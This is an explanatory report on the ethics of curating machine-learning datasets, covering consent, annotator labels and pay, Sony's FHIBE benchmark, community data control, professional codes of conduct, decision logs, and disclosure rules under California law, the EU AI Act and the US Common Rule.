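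It helps to ask whether a project needs data from particular people. A study of ministers' speeches does, even if the ministers object. The developers of a face detector can ask for volunteers, because they don't need any particular person's face.

A developer who needs a billion pictures could never ask everyone in them for consent. Andrews and colleagues admit that their recommendations may not extend to datasets of that size, but argue that the pursuit of scale is itself part of the problem. That is an argument for building something else, and a developer who thinks large models do a lot of good has no reason to accept it.

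### What withdrawal can achieve after training

Deleting a photograph doesn't change a model already trained on it. The sure way to remove the photograph's influence is to retrain the model without it, and no developer will spend millions of dollars on that for one person. But a developer can leave out all withdrawn data when it trains the next version. Withdrawal also stops the dataset's maintainers from giving out new copies of the photograph, which may matter far more to someone hiding from a violent partner than the photograph's tiny effect on a model.

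Withdrawal works much better for test data, because testing doesn't change the model. The maintainers can remove a photograph, and every later test runs without it. Sony allows people to use FHIBE only for testing or to train tools that detect or reduce bias. However, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) records that participants had to accept that withdrawing could not affect publications or software that others had already derived from their data.

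### Who decides the labels

Most makers of image datasets have had annotators, the people who label data, guess each subject's gender, race or age from a picture. These guesses are often poor. In one large collection, MIAP, annotators could not put 40.2% of the people into an age group. Annotators also tend to be less accurate about people outside their own demographic group. Some makers throw out pictures on which annotators disagree, which removes many of the people who don't fit a stereotype, such as those of mixed ethnicity.

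Andrews and colleagues recommend asking image subjects directly for details such as their exact age when the picture was taken, their pronouns, and their ancestry, chosen from the United Nations' list of world regions. People should be able to select several answers, write their own, or decline to answer. The team should separately record visible features such as skin colour and hairstyle, along with the lighting and the camera. It should report disability and pregnancy only as totals, since publishing them for each person could put someone at risk.

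Self-description and observed appearance are useful for different questions. A company that wants to know whether its product works as well for transgender men as for other men has to ask people how they describe themselves. If it wants to know why a detector misses certain faces, skin tone, hair and lighting are more useful, because the software receives only pixels. A stranger's guess is the right label in one case, when researchers want to know whether people are treated worse because of the race they appear to be, since a prejudiced shop guard, for example, acts on his guess even when it is wrong. The checklist allows inferred labels if teams justify them.

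The recommended categories also have problems. A Black Brazilian could truthfully give their ancestry as South American, West African or both, and ancestry doesn't record race, which a court hearing a discrimination case would want to know. Turkish and Finnish use one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a question about pronouns makes sense to their speakers only in another language. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang defends asking for pronouns because people usually disclose them in public anyway, whereas gender identity and sex can be much more sensitive. That is a good reason for a dataset anyone can download, but a weaker one for a company's private tests.

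### The feminist approach to curation

Leavy, Siapera and O'Sullivan (2021), in *Ethical data curation for AI*, want curators to question the categories themselves. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know and whose knowledge others take seriously, and on critical theories of race, which examine how institutions create racial categories and keep them in use. Leavy and colleagues set out four principles. As an example, suppose a hospital collects doctors' notes to train a model that recommends pain relief:

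- *Examine the perspectives in the data.* The notes record how much pain doctors thought their patients had. A curator would find out who wrote them and about whom, and would rename the column "pain" as "doctor's estimate of pain".
- *Recognise that knowledge is reflexive*, meaning that descriptions of society also help to shape it. If doctors follow the model, its recommendations will turn up in next year's notes as medical practice. Leavy and colleagues want curators to take "an activist stance", so this one would try to correct a pattern of undertreatment before training.
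- *Analyse the theory in the data.* A note that calls a patient "non-compliant" assumes that the patient refused treatment, when perhaps they couldn't afford it. The curator would split the category or drop it.
- *Include subjugated and new forms of knowledge*, meaning what less powerful groups know and official records omit. The curator would collect patients' own accounts, including those of people who had stopped coming to the hospital.

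*Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warns that pursuing accuracy may lead to more surveillance of marginalised groups, and recommends involving affected people in data curation.

A more basic objection is that the principles don't settle disagreements. Suppose a curator is labelling comments as abusive or not and asks gay readers about a word that some of them now use with pride. The older readers call it abuse and the younger ones don't. The curator has included both perspectives, as the principles require, and still doesn't know which label to use.

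Philosophers have made a similar objection to standpoint theory, a branch of feminist epistemology which holds that people on the margins can come to understand things about society that the powerful miss. The objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* calls the bias paradox, is that if there is no neutral position from which to judge, no one can judge that the marginalised position is better. Sandra Harding answers that people reach a standpoint by reflecting critically on their experience, not automatically by belonging to a group. Standpoint theorists also still expect a claim to fit the evidence and explain it well. Archaeologists who paid attention to gender, for example, studied netting and basketry and so gained evidence for re-examining established hypotheses. Tobias Engqvist, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argues that the theory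 doesn't contradict itself.

These replies work for disputes about facts. If doctors and patients disagree about whether a hospital undertreats pain, better evidence can show who is right. The readers in the other example agree about the facts but disagree about whether the word should count as abuse. A curator can record both labels and who gave them, but a filter has to delete the comment or keep it, so somebody needs the authority to decide. Leavy and colleagues offer no decision procedure because they aim to encourage a "virtue ethics" of good character and judgement among developers, but a project with several curators will still need a procedure.

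### Pay, disturbing material and credit

Annotators and other crowdworkers often earn less than the advertised rate. If a task pays p and takes t hours, and the client rejects a share r of the work without paying for it, the hourly wage is

w = p(1 − r)/t.

A client who offers 20 cents for a task and expects it to take a minute will advertise $12 an hour. If the task takes 90 seconds and the client rejects 10% of the work, the worker earns $7.20 an hour. A curator can check the actual hourly rate by timing a few workers and counting rejected tasks. Andrews and colleagues report that clients sometimes refuse payment using opaque quality criteria, and that remote workers struggle to form unions. They recommend paying more than the minimum wage where the worker lives, and more again for complex tasks. They also recommend giving workers plain instructions and an anonymous way to complain.

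Pay alone doesn't make up for harmful work. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of violence and child sexual abuse for OpenAI, through an outsourcing firm, for less than $2 an hour. Developers need examples of such material to build a filter for it, but they can reduce workers' exposure by first removing known images with hash lists, and by showing pictures small, blurred or in grey. Workers also need to know what they will see before they accept the job, and to be able to stop without losing pay. Whether ethics committees must treat crowdworkers as human subjects is a separate legal question.

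Annotators rarely receive credit. Andrews and colleagues want dataset makers to treat them as contributors and record who they are and what they did. The Distributed AI Research Institute's *Documentation & accountability* similarly describes data workers as knowledgeable builders of AI systems. Records of who labelled what also let users of the data see whether annotators from different backgrounds labelled the same thing differently, which a majority vote hides. Credit can conflict with privacy, however. Someone who labelled hate speech may not want their name on it, so workers should choose whether to be named.

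### Testing the recommendations: FHIBE

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, came out in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony vetted ten data vendors, tried out six and selected four. The vendors recruited people online, and Sony told them not to pay participants for bringing in friends, in case this led to pressure. The invitation had to warn people that others might misuse their pictures, for instance for deepfakes. Xiang and colleagues and Hutiri and Hoag report enough detail to compare the project with the checklist:

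| Recommendation | What Sony did | Did Sony meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent from everyone pictured | Required signed forms and a short English test; removed bystanders from the pictures | Mostly, but it could not always verify who had signed |
| Easy withdrawal | Accepts requests by email or online and acts within 30 days; people keep their pay, and users must delete the old version | Yes, for the dataset itself |
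| Guardian's consent and assent for children and vulnerable adults | Excluded both groups | Avoided the problem |
| Attention to the law where each person lives | Recorded country of residence; excluded mainland China, sanctioned countries and four US states | Partly by exclusion |
| Labels from the subjects themselves | Asked them for age, pronouns, ancestry and appearance; left outlines, head pose and camera distance to annotators | Yes |
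| Fair pay | Required at least the local minimum wage; the median for people in the pictures was 12 times that | Yes, on the vendors' figures |
| Credit for annotators | Published an anonymous ID with each annotation, and personal details if the annotator agreed | In part |

The four excluded states are California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, which Andrews and colleagues also single out for their rules on biometric identifiers. FHIBE therefore leaves out some of the Americans with the strongest legal rights over their facial data. It does include people from the European Union, though, so strict law doesn't make collection impossible.

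Pay of 12 times the minimum wage may be too high rather than exploitatively low. In lower-middle-income countries, where about 71% of the pictures come from, it might persuade people to ignore the risks. The sums were probably modest, though. Sony's collection costs averaged $10.75 a picture, including whatever the vendors kept, so somebody who submitted six pictures would typically have received less than $65. That could still matter a great deal to a poor family, but it is very different from the case of the homeless people.

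Fraud was the harder problem. Sony collected 28,703 pictures and rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for not meeting its specifications. It rejected another 5,855, about a fifth of the total, because of faulty consent or copyright forms. It then removed 3,848 that looked suspicious, for example because a landmark didn't match the place the person had given. Staff searched online for pictures of a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found matches for 14 of them, or 3.5%. Sony removed those 14, but at the same rate, about 57 of the 1,617 people outside the sample would also have pictures online. Some of them may have submitted pictures of themselves that they had also posted online, but others may be strangers who never consented.

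Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own ethical choices attracted fraud. Basing pay on local minimum wages gave people a reason to claim they lived somewhere richer, and vendors offered more to groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. A curator could reduce the problem by photographing people in person, but this would cost more and produce less varied pictures.

#### What FHIBE revealed about models

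Detailed labels helped explain biases as well as find them. Face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". Baldness explained much of this gap for one detector, RetinaFace. Three face-verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, did worse on people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to those people's more varied hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces, which would also address the worry about surveillance.

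The labels also helped to explain why two datasets gave opposite results. Software that detects people was more accurate for darker skin in FHIBE but less accurate for darker skin in another dataset, FACET. For one detector, the difference in FHIBE was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at pictures showing most of the body.

Results differed most between groups defined by several traits at once, and the differences were larger when those traits included both skin tone and ancestry than when they included only one. This supports recording both how people describe themselves and how they look. But part of the effect may be arithmetic, because dividing people into more and smaller groups tends to widen the gap between the best and worst results.

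Xiang and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that connect images with text. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as though men were the default. BLIP-2, asked what crime a person had committed, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. Both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

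#### What its size rules out

Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of 9 pictures each. If a model makes no mistakes on 9 independent, randomly sampled pictures, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 28%. The true uncertainty is greater because each main subject appears in six pictures on average, so 9 pictures may show only two people. FHIBE can support conclusions about broad groups, but for most of the narrow ones it can only suggest possible problems to investigate.

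FHIBE can't be used to test how well a system works for children, because it contains no pictures of children. Its terms also forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. This protects the people pictured from having their images used to improve those tools, but it also stops outside auditors from using FHIBE to check police software for bias.

Collecting training data this way would be extremely expensive. Collection for FHIBE cost $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is about $74 for each published picture, excluding the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project at various points over two to three years. At $10.75 a picture, collecting as many images as CommonPool contains would cost about $138 billion. Even at the $1.08 a picture spent on GeoDE, a dataset of objects without identifiable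 people, it would cost almost $14 billion. Xiang told AIhub that she hopes developers will learn to train on smaller datasets while curators find cheaper ways to collect ethically. A large company can already meet most of the recommendations for a dataset used in testing, as FHIBE demonstrates. A university group would struggle with the fixed costs, which is why Andrews and colleagues suggest sharing them through consortia.

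### Control by communities

Individual consent doesn't work well for things that belong to a group. A singer can agree to a recording of a ceremonial song, but their community may have rules about who is allowed to hear it. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance summarise it as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Curators outside Indigenous communities have also taken an interest in the CARE Principles. Mikala Narlock of the Data Curation Network told the Digital Repository of Ireland that they are one of the main ways the network discusses curation as a form of care.

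Mukurtu, a free software platform for digital archives, lets communities control how their material is shared. It grew out of work with the Warumungu people of central Australia. A community sets "cultural protocols" for its material, and the software shows each item only to the people those protocols allow. For instance, a community might restrict a recording of a women's ceremony to women, or a photograph of someone who has died to the family. The community can also add its own explanation next to a museum's description.

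A machine-learning project could adopt this by letting a community council approve each use of a dataset, much like the participants' board that Andrews and colleagues suggest. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has gone further. It gathered recordings from Māori speakers, used them to build its own speech recognition, and controls who else may use the data. The community can benefit from the technology without giving the recordings to an outside company.

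Mukurtu's protocols stop working once somebody copies an item out of the archive, and they don't carry over to a model trained on it. A developer who trained a model on the women's recording would have no reliable way to limit what it learned to women who use it. The community would have to refuse training or, like Te Hiku Media, keep control of the model too. Copyright law often doesn't help, because it protects individual authors for a limited time, and many traditional songs have no known author or are too old.

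Community control also requires a community that can make decisions. The Warumungu have elders and established rules about who may know what, but elderly Reddit users, or people who share a physical feature, have no council to decide for them. Where a council exists, its members may disagree, and its leaders may not represent the women or young people in the group. Community control therefore suits languages, ceremonies and other shared heritage much better than it suits a billion unrelated photographs.

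## Writing a code of conduct and keeping records that make it enforceable

Consent forms, collection policies and community councils protect people only if curators follow them even when it is inconvenient. Jo and Gebru want machine learning to adopt standard codes of conduct and procedures for reviewing violations. Many professional codes already cover data, but few have strong review procedures.

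### What six codes ask of people who handle data

The Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*, last revised in August 2025, asks archivists to document all their policy decisions about collections. It also asks them to protect people's privacy, especially when those people had no say in the creation or use of the records, and not to copy culturally sensitive material without express permission from the community it came from. A developer who scraped recordings of restricted ceremonies from a museum's website would violate this standard.

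The *ARA Code of Ethics* (2024) of the Archives and Records Association, which represents archivists in the UK and Ireland, is more detailed. Under the code, members should never accept documents they have reason to believe were obtained illegally or unethically. They should watch for bias towards material that is easy to get, which Jo and Gebru object to in datasets made from Twitter. Where possible, they should make sure people have consented to the use of information about them.

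That last duty has exceptions. Two of them let members go ahead without consent if the information is already public or if there are too many people to ask. Anyone who scrapes the web could claim both. A machine-learning code that copied these exceptions would permit much of what critics of scraping object to. The association tells members who rely on an exception to take particular care not to harm living people, but a curator can't do that without examining the data.

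The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, updated its ethics code in 2018 for the first time since 1992. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, the code's drafters deliberately followed the GDPR on privacy. Under the code, companies should collect only the personal information they need, protect it from unauthorised use, and give people a choice about how it is used.

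The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) are closer to a curator's daily work. Under these guidelines, practitioners should use data only in ways that the people in the data have agreed to, or consider those people's interests where consent isn't required. They should also find out where the data came from and what restrictions apply before starting. A researcher who downloaded MS-Celeb-1M from a file-sharing site without looking for its licence would fail in this last duty.

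Two codes come from machine learning. The NeurIPS conference has a code of ethics for the research it publishes. BigScience, the project that assembled the ROOTS text collection, wrote an ethical charter that sets out its participants' shared values, such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility.

| Code | A main duty concerning data | Whom it covers | Who hears complaints | Heaviest penalty |
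|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of American Archivists | Document decisions about collections | Archivists | Nobody | None |
| Archives and Records Association | Keep a permanent record of the reasons for appraisal decisions | Individual members | Three members of its board | Loss of membership |
| ACM | Collect as little personal information as possible | Computing professionals, but only members face penalties | The chair of its ethics committee, then its council | Expulsion |
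| American Statistical Association | Use data only as people have consented, where consent applies | Anyone who practises statistics | Its board, for certified data scientists only | Loss of the certificate |
| NeurIPS | Respect privacy and consent; avoid withdrawn datasets | Authors who submit papers | Ethics reviewers, if a reviewer flags the paper | Rejection of the paper |
| BigScience | Work openly and take responsibility for its effects | Participants in the project | No disciplinary body | None |

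Tractenberg (2023) argues in *What is "ethical AI"?* that the ACM and statistical codes apply to everybody who uses computing or statistics, regardless of job title or membership. This is a reasonable view of what people owe others, but people who never joined either body have nobody to hold them to the codes. The Archives and Records Association narrows this gap slightly by making members responsible for people they supervise, including consultants and volunteers. A code for curators could likewise make them responsible for the engineers and annotators who work under them.

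### Why professional bodies are reluctant to police their codes

The Society of American Archivists removed the enforcement clause from its code in 2003. Its president, Frank Boles, defended the decision in 2009, after members demanded an investigation of a researcher's allegations about the US National Archives. Boles asked how the society would choose fair judges, what rules of evidence they would follow, and how certain they would have to be. If a court later found that the judges had wronged someone, both they and the society might have to pay damages.

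Boles also had evidence from the American Historical Association, which heard complaints against historians for 15 years and stopped in 2003 because its council thought the modest benefits did not justify the time and effort.

Other bodies have answered the procedural questions. Under the bye-laws of the Archives and Records Association (2022), anyone may complain about a member, and three board members decide whether to investigate. The accused gets at least 28 days' notice, may bring a lawyer and witnesses, and can appeal to the full board. ACM's 2022 rules set the standard of proof at "more likely than not" and required three quarters of its council to agree on a penalty. Appeals now go to a separate committee, and ACM asks for new material or substantive information that might change the decision.

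These rules show that a professional body can design a fair hearing, but not that hearings improve conduct. That is difficult to find out because the ACM tells participants to keep proceedings confidential, though it may announce the result to members. Communications of the ACM reports that some people want the ACM to disclose more about the violations it finds. Curators can learn from a ruling, for example on whether they may use a public photograph, only if it is published.

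The ACM's time limit on complaints is also a poor fit for datasets. A person normally has to complain within 180 days of the alleged violation, although the chair may accept late complaints. Hong and colleagues published their audit of CommonPool about two years after the dataset's release, and Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M roughly three years after releasing it. A code for curators should count the limit from the day someone discovers the fault, or treat each new release of the data as a new act.

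How much a penalty matters depends on how much the person needs the organisation. The ACM can expel members and bar them from its conferences and publications, which would hurt an academic who publishes there but might hardly affect an engineer at a company. The American Statistical Association (ASA) is trying a different incentive, a voluntary certificate for data scientists that it launched in April 2026, according to Amstat News. The ASA's *Disciplinary Matters* allows its board to revoke the certificate for breaches of the ethical guidelines. The association then removes the person's name from the public list but makes no other public report. Revocation could become a serious penalty if employers start to require the certificate, but it has no effect on people who never apply.

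### A clause that a panel could enforce

A complaints panel also needs rules precise enough to apply. The Archives and Records Association has a promising one, which asks members to "keep a permanent record documenting the rationale for appraisal and conservation decisions". As it stands, though, a curator could write the record after somebody complained, or give "high quality" as the reason for everything. A version for datasets might read:

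> Before releasing any version of a dataset, the lead curator must enter every source and every filter in a decision log. Each entry must give the date, who made the decision, which line of the collection policy they applied, what evidence they examined, and any objections. Nobody may alter an entry, but staff may add dated corrections. The lead curator must show the log to the complaints panel within 14 days of a request. Releasing a version that uses a source or filter without a complete entry is a breach.

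The panel can now check for a breach by comparing two lists. Let R be the sources and filters used in a release, and let L be those with a complete log entry dated before it. The curator has broken the rule if anything is in R but not in L, or in symbols if

R ∖ L ≠ ∅.

If a release draws on 30 sources and the log has complete entries for only 28, the panel can prove two omissions without establishing what anyone intended. To do this, it needs an accurate list of the release's sources, so the code should require the curator to publish the list or deposit it with the panel.

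A dishonest curator could still backdate entries. To guard against this, the team can compute a cryptographic hash of the log each month and send it to an outside body without revealing the log. If anyone later changes even one letter of an old entry, the hash of that month's log will no longer match the deposited one.

At ten minutes an entry, logging 1,000 websites would take about 167 hours, far less than the 2,330 hours estimated earlier for appraising them.

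A curator who honestly records "we took these photographs because they were free" has complied with this clause, even though the reason is bad. The code therefore also needs clauses about the choices themselves. Some can be equally precise, such as a ban on using any dataset in a register of withdrawn datasets. Others, such as a duty to avoid unfair outcomes, will always depend on the panel's judgement, but the panel can at least base that judgement on the log.

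### Whether codes change what people do

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full one. They told the control group only that the company had strong ethical standards.

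Everyone then read 11 short scenarios in random order and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers took most scenarios from real questions on a programmers' forum and the rest from an earlier study of business students. In one, the choice was between taking company data home on a personal hard drive and staying late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

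The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' responses in any scenario. Excluding two students who seemed not to have looked at the full code or the project description for long enough didn't change this. In the Volkswagen-like scenario, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

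The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, however. Combining students and professionals, 26 of 78 people in the code group (33.3%) and 28 of 90 in the control group (31.1%) would have written the software. For two groups of size n₁ and n₂ with shares p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

which here comes to 14 percentage points. The result is compatible with a code that makes 12 people in a hundred refuse, and equally with one that makes things worse. The margin is similar for the scenario about collecting users' data, the closest to a curator's work. There, 56% of the code group and 42% of the control group chose the second option, a gap that could be due to chance.

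Both groups heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM's text adds to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not behaviour. People may well answer a questionnaire more virtuously than they would act at work, which makes the number willing to cheat more worrying.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal did seem to matter. Of the 19 students who mentioned it when asked afterwards about news stories, none would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers the consequences of similar decisions might work better than a code. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The idea would be easy to test on curators by giving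 half of them the history of a withdrawn dataset and the other half a list of principles.

Research on codes of conduct in other occupations is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite Susan Harrington's work on employees who handle information systems, which found that codes did little to prevent computer misuse and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. This is relevant to datasets because so many people share the work that each can truthfully point to someone else. A log that names who made each decision addresses this problem more directly than a list of values.

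The best evidence for enforcement comes from a 2010 review by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, who combined three decades of research on unethical choices at work. After they accounted for other features of the workplace, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Much of the underlying research is correlational, and firms that enforce their codes may be better run in other ways. Still, the findings give more reason to spend money on a complaints procedure than on refining the code's wording.

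### Whether a code protects curators from their employers

Defenders of codes can reply that an experiment like McNamara's tests the wrong thing. A code may not change what a developer thinks is right, but a curator under pressure could cite it as grounds to refuse, with a professional body's support. The experiment did not test this use, because the fictional company had adopted the code itself and nobody had to use it against the boss.

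The Archives and Records Association clearly intends its code to work this way. It suggests that members tell an employer that their professional status commits them to the code's principles and that following those principles protects the employer's reputation. Members can also ask the association's chief executive for confidential advice.

Its support has limits. If an employer overrules the objection, a member who carries out the order does not breach the code, as long as the member documented both the objection and the instruction. According to the advice on breaches that accompanies the Archives and Records Association's *ARA Code of Ethics* (2026), the association can't guarantee that it will act on a member's behalf. An employer might regard a confidential request for advice as a breach of contract. If the order is illegal as well as unethical, the member may be personally liable.

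Excusing the employee is humane, since an association that can't pay someone's salary shouldn't demand that they lose it. But it means the code doesn't restrain a determined employer. Objections can fail when they stay inside a company. At Volkswagen, according to McNamara and colleagues, engineers complained to management about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities.

These documents show that the association offers help, but not how often it has changed an employer's mind. The claim that codes offer protection is therefore plausible but largely untested. Keeping records may be the most useful part of a code, because a manager can be held responsible if the curator has recorded an objection and the order that overruled it.

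Alternatively, employers can put the code into their own rules. Boles recommended following the American Library Association, which encourages members to get its code adopted as workplace policy, so that each library enforces it among its staff. A laboratory could write the logging clause into its contracts with curators and data vendors. Such contracts would cover people who belong to no professional body and make dismissal or non-payment a possible penalty. An employer can enforce the rule against careless staff but won't do so if it wants the rule broken, so outsiders also need access to some of the records.

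### Datasheets and decision logs

The best-known record for a machine-learning dataset is Gebru and colleagues' datasheet. Its questions cover, in order, why the dataset was made, what it contains, how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled, which uses are suitable, and how the dataset will be distributed and maintained. Gebru and colleagues advise makers to read the questions before collecting any data, so that a question about consent can still affect what they do.

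A datasheet describes the dataset, while a decision log records the decisions that produced it. Suppose a team considers a collection of hospital letters, accepts it over one member's objection, and removes it a month later because the letters name patients. The datasheet for the finished dataset might correctly omit all of this. Anyone reading the log would see that the team had ignored a warning, and the next team would know not to try the same source.

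Jo and Gebru treat datasheets as the counterpart of archives' appraisal records. They also want curators to keep a running record of additions and removals, which is more demanding. For example, without that record, nobody can tell whether curators looked for rural speakers and found none, or never looked.

#### How well makers document their datasets

Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated dataset documentation twice in 2024. For the first evaluation, they developed a rubric from work on archives, libraries and digital curation, and applied it to 25 datasets from NeurIPS. The rubric covers a dataset's purpose, the ethics of making it, how the data were collected and processed, their quality, and arrangements for finding and reusing them. For each topic, assessors judge whether the documentation meets a minimum standard and how far it exceeds that towards a standard of excellence.

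They found that machine-learning researchers struggle to apply standard curation principles. Machine learning and data curation use some of the same words with different meanings, and assessors could interpret many criteria in more than one way. It was also hard to write a rubric that people without curation training could use, and to decide how much documentation it is fair to expect from a dataset's makers.

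People may interpret the same term in a code differently. An archivist who calls a photograph authentic means that its recorded origin is true, whereas an engineer might mean only that a camera took it. If trained assessors can disagree about whether a datasheet meets a criterion, a panel should not expel someone for failing it. This is a reason to limit enforceable clauses to dates, names and lists, and to use broader criteria for advice.

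In the second evaluation, the team scored 60 datasets published in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track between 2021 and 2023. The documentation most needed improvement on environmental impact, ethical considerations and data management, which includes whether anyone will be able to find and use the data in future. Authors in this track expect reviewers to examine their documentation, so datasets released elsewhere may well be worse documented.

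Both studies graded what makers wrote down, which may differ from what they did. A team could have obtained consent from everyone and forgotten to mention it, or copied an ethics statement from another paper without following it. The low marks for ethics are therefore stronger evidence of missing documentation than of unethical collection. The distinction matters less for enforcement, because a panel can't rely on consent that nobody recorded.

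### What the law makes developers disclose

Legislators can compel a company to publish information, which professional bodies can't do. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems available to Californians that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. It requires only a "high-level summary", whose twelve categories include sources, copyrighted material, personal information and any data cleaning. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

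Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the company argues that disclosure would take its trade secrets, violating the Fifth Amendment, and force it to speak, violating the First. In March 2026 a federal court in California refused to block the law, and xAI is appealing. The law requires only a high-level summary, which a company can provide without giving competitors much they could use. The trade-secret argument would be stronger against a rule that required a full list of sources.

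The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, it requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data that follows a template from the European Commission. The template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. This is much more specific than anything California requires. A newspaper can look for its own domain in the list, but a person whose photograph appeared on a small website still can't tell whether the developer used the photograph.

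The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a far heavier penalty than expulsion from a professional body.

Article 10, on data governance, comes closest to requiring curation. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens applicants for jobs or loans. When managing their data, developers must consider design choices, where the data came from, the assumptions behind the data, possible biases and any gaps. For personal data, they must also consider the original purpose of collection. A good collection policy and decision log would supply most of this information.

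Article 10 does not apply yet, however. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Disclosing contents without reasons

Orr, who had earlier interviewed dataset creators with Crawford, argued in October 2026 that better disclosures of this kind would still not make developers accountable. A list of contents shows what a developer included but not why, and people who want to contest a decision need to know the reasons for it. Developers also tend to write documentation after the fact, as a tidy account in which each step leads to the next. This hides the improvised choices and makes the decisions look inevitable.

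Orr gives web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, as one example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. A disclosure that the data came from "publicly available internet sources" would be accurate whatever the company chose.

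Orr is right about the disclosures so far. OpenAI's summary mentions public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. This is partly because the law requires so little detail. Two of California's twelve categories do concern reasons, since developers must say how the datasets serve the system's purpose and what any cleaning was meant to achieve. But a developer can answer both in a sentence about improving performance.

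Recording reasons alone would not be enough either. Critics discovered the bias in C4's obscenity filter, for example, only by examining what it had removed. Outsiders need the data to test whether a stated reason is true, and they need the reason to argue that the developer should have chosen differently. Logging each decision when it is made also avoids the tidy retelling that Orr criticises.

The main obstacle to keeping candid records is legal risk. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have already encouraged developers to reveal less about their data, and a candid log would be more dangerous to a company than a vague summary. If an entry recorded that staff knowingly used a pirated source, the copyright owner's lawyers could demand it in court. A cautious company might therefore tell its curators not to write such things down.

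Confidential inspection would solve part of this problem. The AI Act already requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers how they obtained and selected their data, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Regulators could ask for dated decision logs as part of that documentation. Copyright owners might still obtain a log through the courts, but companies could no longer avoid that risk by keeping no records, so it would not fall only on the more careful ones.

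## Deciding whether an ethics committee must review a dataset

Unlike a complaints panel, an ethics committee can act before somebody has broken a code. In the United States, the Common Rule sets the limits of a committee's authority, and many dataset projects fall outside them.

### The Common Rule's test

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees the Common Rule, whose current version took effect in July 2018. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) can be reduced to five questions. A project needs ordinary committee review if the answer to the first four is yes and the answer to the last is no.

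1. Does the rule apply to the institution's work? It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and some institutions agree to follow it more widely. A company that builds a dataset with its own money is usually outside it.
2. Is the project research? The rule means by this a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It leaves out journalism, biography and oral history that focus directly on the individuals concerned.
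3. Is the person alive? The dead are not human subjects.
4. Do the researchers have the relevant kind of information about that person? Either they obtain it by intervening or interacting with the person, which includes simply communicating, and then use, study or analyse it. Or they obtain, use, study, analyse or generate private information that identifies the person. Information is private if it records behaviour that the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record.
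5. Is the project exempt? The rule lists several kinds of mostly low-risk research that escape most of its requirements.

The definition of a human subject can be written in symbols. For a living person, let I mean that the researchers obtain information about the person through interaction or intervention, U that they use, study or analyse that information, and P that they handle or generate identifiable private information about the person. The person is a human subject if

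(I ∧ U) ∨ P,

that is, if both I and U are true, or if P is.

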